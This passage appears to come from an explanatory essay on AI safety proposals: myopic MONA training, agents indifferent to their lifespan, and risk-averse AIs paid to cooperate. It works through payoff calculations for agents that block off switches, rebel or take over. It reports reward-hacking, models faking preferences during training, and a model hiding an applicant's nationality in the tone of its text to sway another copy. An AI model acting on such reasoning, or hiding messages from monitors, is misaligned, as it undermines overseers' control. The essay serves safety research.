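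MONA does not prevent an agent from cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still have written a program that listed the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they expected developers to catch by other means.

### Indifference to the length of life

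Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, wants to remove the motive to resist shutdown without making agents short-sighted. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent would rather earn 100 than 90 in a life of 50 periods, but has no preference between a life of 50 periods and one of 60. Under some further conditions, it maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lifespans. It therefore will not give up utility to change when its overseers shut it down.

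Suppose an agent runs for either 10 or 100 periods, earns 1 unit of reward per period, and can give up 5 units to block its off switch.

| | Leaves the switch alone | Blocks the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 50% | 1% |
| Total reward if it runs for 10 periods | 10 | 5 |
| Total reward if it runs for 100 periods | 100 | 95 |
| Expected reward | 55 | 94.1 |

An ordinary agent blocks its off switch because doing so raises its expected reward. Thornley's agent leaves the switch alone, because blocking it would make the agent worse off whether it ran for a short time or a long one. In Saklakov's model of a machine facing shutdown, the only benefit of a takeover is a longer life. A machine with Thornley's preferences would weigh only its losses from the fight and the turn it lost, so it would cooperate at any discount factor.

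In an early test of the idea, Thornley and several colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. They reduced the reward each time an agent repeated a run of the same length. The agents learned to collect coins effectively while choosing at random between long and short runs.

This removes one reason for precautionary aggression but leaves others. Suppose the neighbour in the opening case would ruin the agent's income but leave it running. Every long life would then be worse with the neighbour in it, so a patient agent would have as much reason to attack as before. The same applies to overseers who might cut its rewards. The agent would also spend nothing to stop a thief from switching it off, so its owners would have to protect it themselves.

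### Paying risk-averse agents to cooperate

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and William MacAskill take another approach that leaves the horizon alone. They would train systems to be risk-averse about money, computing power and other resources, then pay them to cooperate. The utility function they recommend, for wealth of w dollars, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

with α = 0.01 as their main example. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's attitude to a gamble does not depend on how rich it already is. Developers could therefore check its choices without knowing what it owned or expected to earn.

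Because this utility is bounded, control of the universe is worth hardly more to the agent than a thousand dollars. It will prefer a modest payment to a rebellion as long as payment is more likely than victory, so about 394 dollars was enough in the earlier example. With α ten thousand times smaller, the required sum is 3.94 million dollars, or about 1,000 dollars a day if the agent discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. Thornley and MacAskill think this could still be economical for a very capable system. However, an agent that is too risk-averse may prefer a nearly certain theft of 10 dollars to a less certain wage.

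The bargain fails with a machine that is almost sure to win, so Thornley and MacAskill hope to make deals with earlier, less confident systems, paying them to reveal their true goals or help make later systems safe.

### Could risk aversion favour removing threats?

A risk-averse agent dislikes danger, so it may pay much more than a risk-neutral one to eliminate an unlikely threat. If the threat has a probability p of causing a loss of L dollars, an agent with the utility function above should pay up to

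(1/α) ln[1 + p(e^(αL) − 1)].

The table gives this amount for a one-in-a-million threat when α = 0.01.

| Possible loss | Most a risk-neutral agent should pay | Most the risk-averse agent should pay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.0001 | $0.00017 |
| $500 | $0.0005 | $0.015 |
| $1,000 | $0.001 | $2.18 |
| $2,000 | $0.002 | $619 |
| $3,000 | $0.003 | $1,618 |

For larger losses, the agent should give up all but about $1,382 of the amount at stake. A ceiling on utility therefore does not stop an agent from overreacting to tiny risks if there is no floor close below it. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times more than the minimum, to be safe. But an agent with $394,000 has much more to lose than one with $394, so it has a much stronger motive to protect itself.

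But risk aversion also makes the agent wary of dangerous remedies. If a failed attack would harm the agent as much as the threat itself, the agent should attack only if the attack is less likely to fail than the threat is to strike. For a one-off threat with a one-in-a-million chance of striking, the agent would have to be more than 99.9999 per cent sure of success. It would spend heavily on locks, spies and bribes, but would attack only if it was almost certain to win.

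*Risk-Averse AIs* examines a harder case, in which the agent cares about something that could go terribly wrong. The agent likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, and there is a 20 per cent chance that 2,000 red ones will appear. Rebelling has a 50 per cent chance of success, which would prevent this. Cooperating would not prevent it, but would give the agent a 51 per cent chance of being paid enough to make 394 blue paperclips. Rebelling therefore leaves a 10 per cent chance of the full catastrophe, while cooperating leaves a 9.8 per cent chance of it and a 10.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe softened by blue paperclips. The agent narrowly prefers to cooperate, because it values softening a disaster almost as much as preventing one.

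This result requires payment to be about as likely in a catastrophe as at other times, so the bargain is weakest when the threat comes from the people who are supposed to pay. Suppose the agent would be paid in only 30 per cent of the cases in which the red paperclips appeared, perhaps because the people who made them would also cancel its wages. Cooperation would then leave a 14 per cent chance of the full catastrophe, and the agent should rebel however much people offered.

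Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that a risk-averse agent that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny risk of an even worse fate. They advise companies not to combine such risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation, and to aim for agents that follow instructions within rules. They also consider whether an agent might seize control to make the distant future more predictable. In their example, this motive raises the payment the agent needs only from 392.95 to 393.18 paperclips' worth of resources, however uncertain the future is.

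### Evidence on training for risk aversion

Today's leading models are far less risk-averse than the proposal requires. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 per cent of a gamble's expected value to avoid risk at the lowest stakes and roughly 15 per cent at 10 million dollars. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10 to 24 per cent. By contrast, an agent with α = 0.01 would take 70 dollars for certain over an even chance of 10 million. The models do become more cautious as the stakes rise, which is a step in the right direction, but this also means tests with small sums may not predict what a model will do with large ones.

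Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil the recommended preferences in four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, then trained each model to respond as if it had been given the description even when it had not. Some later tests changed the question format, for instance by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". In these tests, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the target choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained directly on questions about gambles. On the two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have accepted.

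As a side effect of the training, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards on a set of test questions. If this reflects a real change in patience, it would weaken their motive to remove distant threats, but it would also make future wages less attractive, so they would need higher pay to cooperate.

None of this shows how a model would behave if it had a real chance to take over, which nobody can safely test. Thornley and MacAskill admit that an ambitious system might pretend to be risk-averse during training. They hope to instil risk aversion before a system has long-term goals to protect, and cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

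### Usefulness on long tasks

Short horizons would be a serious drawback if they made agents useless for the week-long tasks that the leading models can now finish. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that making scientific discoveries and running businesses seem to require some interest in what happens beyond the immediate future. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat. Their example is a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Expert players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

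Long tasks do not always require long preference horizons. A builder can work on a cathedral for a monthly wage, as long as somebody who cares about the finished cathedral decides what to pay for. In MONA, the overseer has this role only during training, so the overseer does not have to approve every step after release. The overseer can also take time over each judgement, or commission research into whether a step is wise. Limits on autonomous operation would interfere more with daily use. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 2,880 actions in an eight-hour day, so a limit of 100 actions in a row would require people to step in 28 times.

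It is uncertain how well MONA works on tasks that last a day, since its experiments with language models had only two steps. Developers would have to choose how much an agent does in each step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate and for no single step to do unacceptable damage. For a very capable system, such steps might be too small for efficient work. The researchers also describe a compromise in which the agent optimises over the next M steps. A longer horizon usually improves performance but makes elaborate cheating more likely. Unlike a discount factor, this method gives no direct weight to rewards beyond the cutoff, however large they are.

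### Goals that outlast training

Carlsmith's point that training on short episodes can leave long-run goals in place also applies to MONA, as Farquhar and colleagues accept. MONA removes the incentive to learn long schemes but cannot ensure that a model has none. A model might already care about the future because it learned from human writing, or because its developers gave it a character with lasting values.

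The boxed agent avoids this objection because its program explicitly calculates which plan brings the most reward in the episode, so its goal does not depend on how training turned out. But nobody can run this design, and a neural network trained in the same sealed room might learn a goal that concerns the world outside. The room would still provide some protection, as long as the operator did not carry out the network's plans after leaving.

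The proposals fail in different circumstances, which is a reason to combine them. If a system trained with MONA still had a secret long-term goal, risk aversion might make it prefer earning a wage to rebelling. If it were also indifferent to how long it ran, as Thornley proposes, the prospect of shutdown would give it no additional reason to rebel. The protection would be weaker if the hidden goal led the system to fake all of these preferences.

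### Harm after the horizon

An agent that ignores everything beyond its horizon also ignores the harm it causes there. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse agents that must stop when they run out of some resource. In their example, an AI assistant is talking to a user who will leave if their satisfaction falls to zero. The user has 10 points of satisfaction left, and there is time for one more answer. The assistant can choose between three replies:

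- Asking for more detail adds 1 point for certain.
- A moderate answer has a 90 per cent chance of adding 10 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20. Its expected value is 7.
- An extreme answer has a 95 per cent chance of adding 10 points and a 5 per cent chance of losing 100. Its expected value is 4.5.

The moderate answer is best for the user. But the assistant can lose no more than the 10 remaining points before the conversation ends, so the moderate answer is worth 8 points to it and the extreme one 9, and it gives the extreme answer. Raising the penalty from 100 points to a million would not change this choice, because the assistant would never incur the additional loss. The designer would instead have to add more than 8 points to the reward for the harmless reply.

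When more rounds remain, the assistant has a reason to keep the user in the conversation, so it switches to the safe reply when satisfaction is low. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that short horizons and small budgets encourage risk-taking, while long horizons encourage caution. Their proofs assume perfectly rational agents that know all the probabilities. Language models may behave differently, although GPT-5.2's gambles near a deadline in Payne's war games fit the pattern.

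A short horizon can therefore replace one kind of dangerous behaviour with another. An agent with an hour left to run has no motive to disable a rival that may become dangerous next year, but it also has no reason to avoid actions that would start a war tomorrow. MONA can reduce this problem because an overseer who foresees the war can withhold approval today, but the agent would still have no reason to avoid harm that the overseer fails to foresee.

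### Chains of short-sighted agents

Several short-sighted agents could sometimes carry out a plan that none of them would pursue alone. A tenant with a one-year lease will plant slow-growing trees if the next tenant will pay for the saplings. Suppose that disabling a rival will bring a reward of 100 in 50 periods, and that each agent cares only about the present period and the next. The last agent would pay almost 100 for the nearly finished plan, the one before it would pay almost as much, and so on back to the first. If each agent passed back only 90 per cent of what it expected to receive, the first would get about 0.5, so this arrangement would work only for plans that cost very little.

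Such a chain requires later agents to be able to reward earlier ones before the earlier agents' horizons end. The boxed agent's design prevents this because nothing that happens after an episode can affect that episode's reward. When agents optimise over several steps, their horizons overlap, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that the effects become hard to predict. Cooperation doesn't require a deliberate bargain, since even the simple learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments sometimes cooperated with their future selves.

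One of the MONA experiments shows that two models can together use forbidden information even when one of them is passive. The researchers changed how they calculated approval in the loan task. Instead of predicting whether a rewritten application would be useful, they gave it to a fixed copy of the model, which learned and gained nothing, and based the approval on that copy's decision. The model in training soon learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its text, which swayed the copy.

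Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on what happens later when another system acts on it. Companies that judge their agents by sales or profits would find this rule hard to apply, because those results depend on what other agents do next. They could at least stop agents from paying one another or leaving each other private messages, although a message hidden in the tone of ordinary text would be hard to detect.
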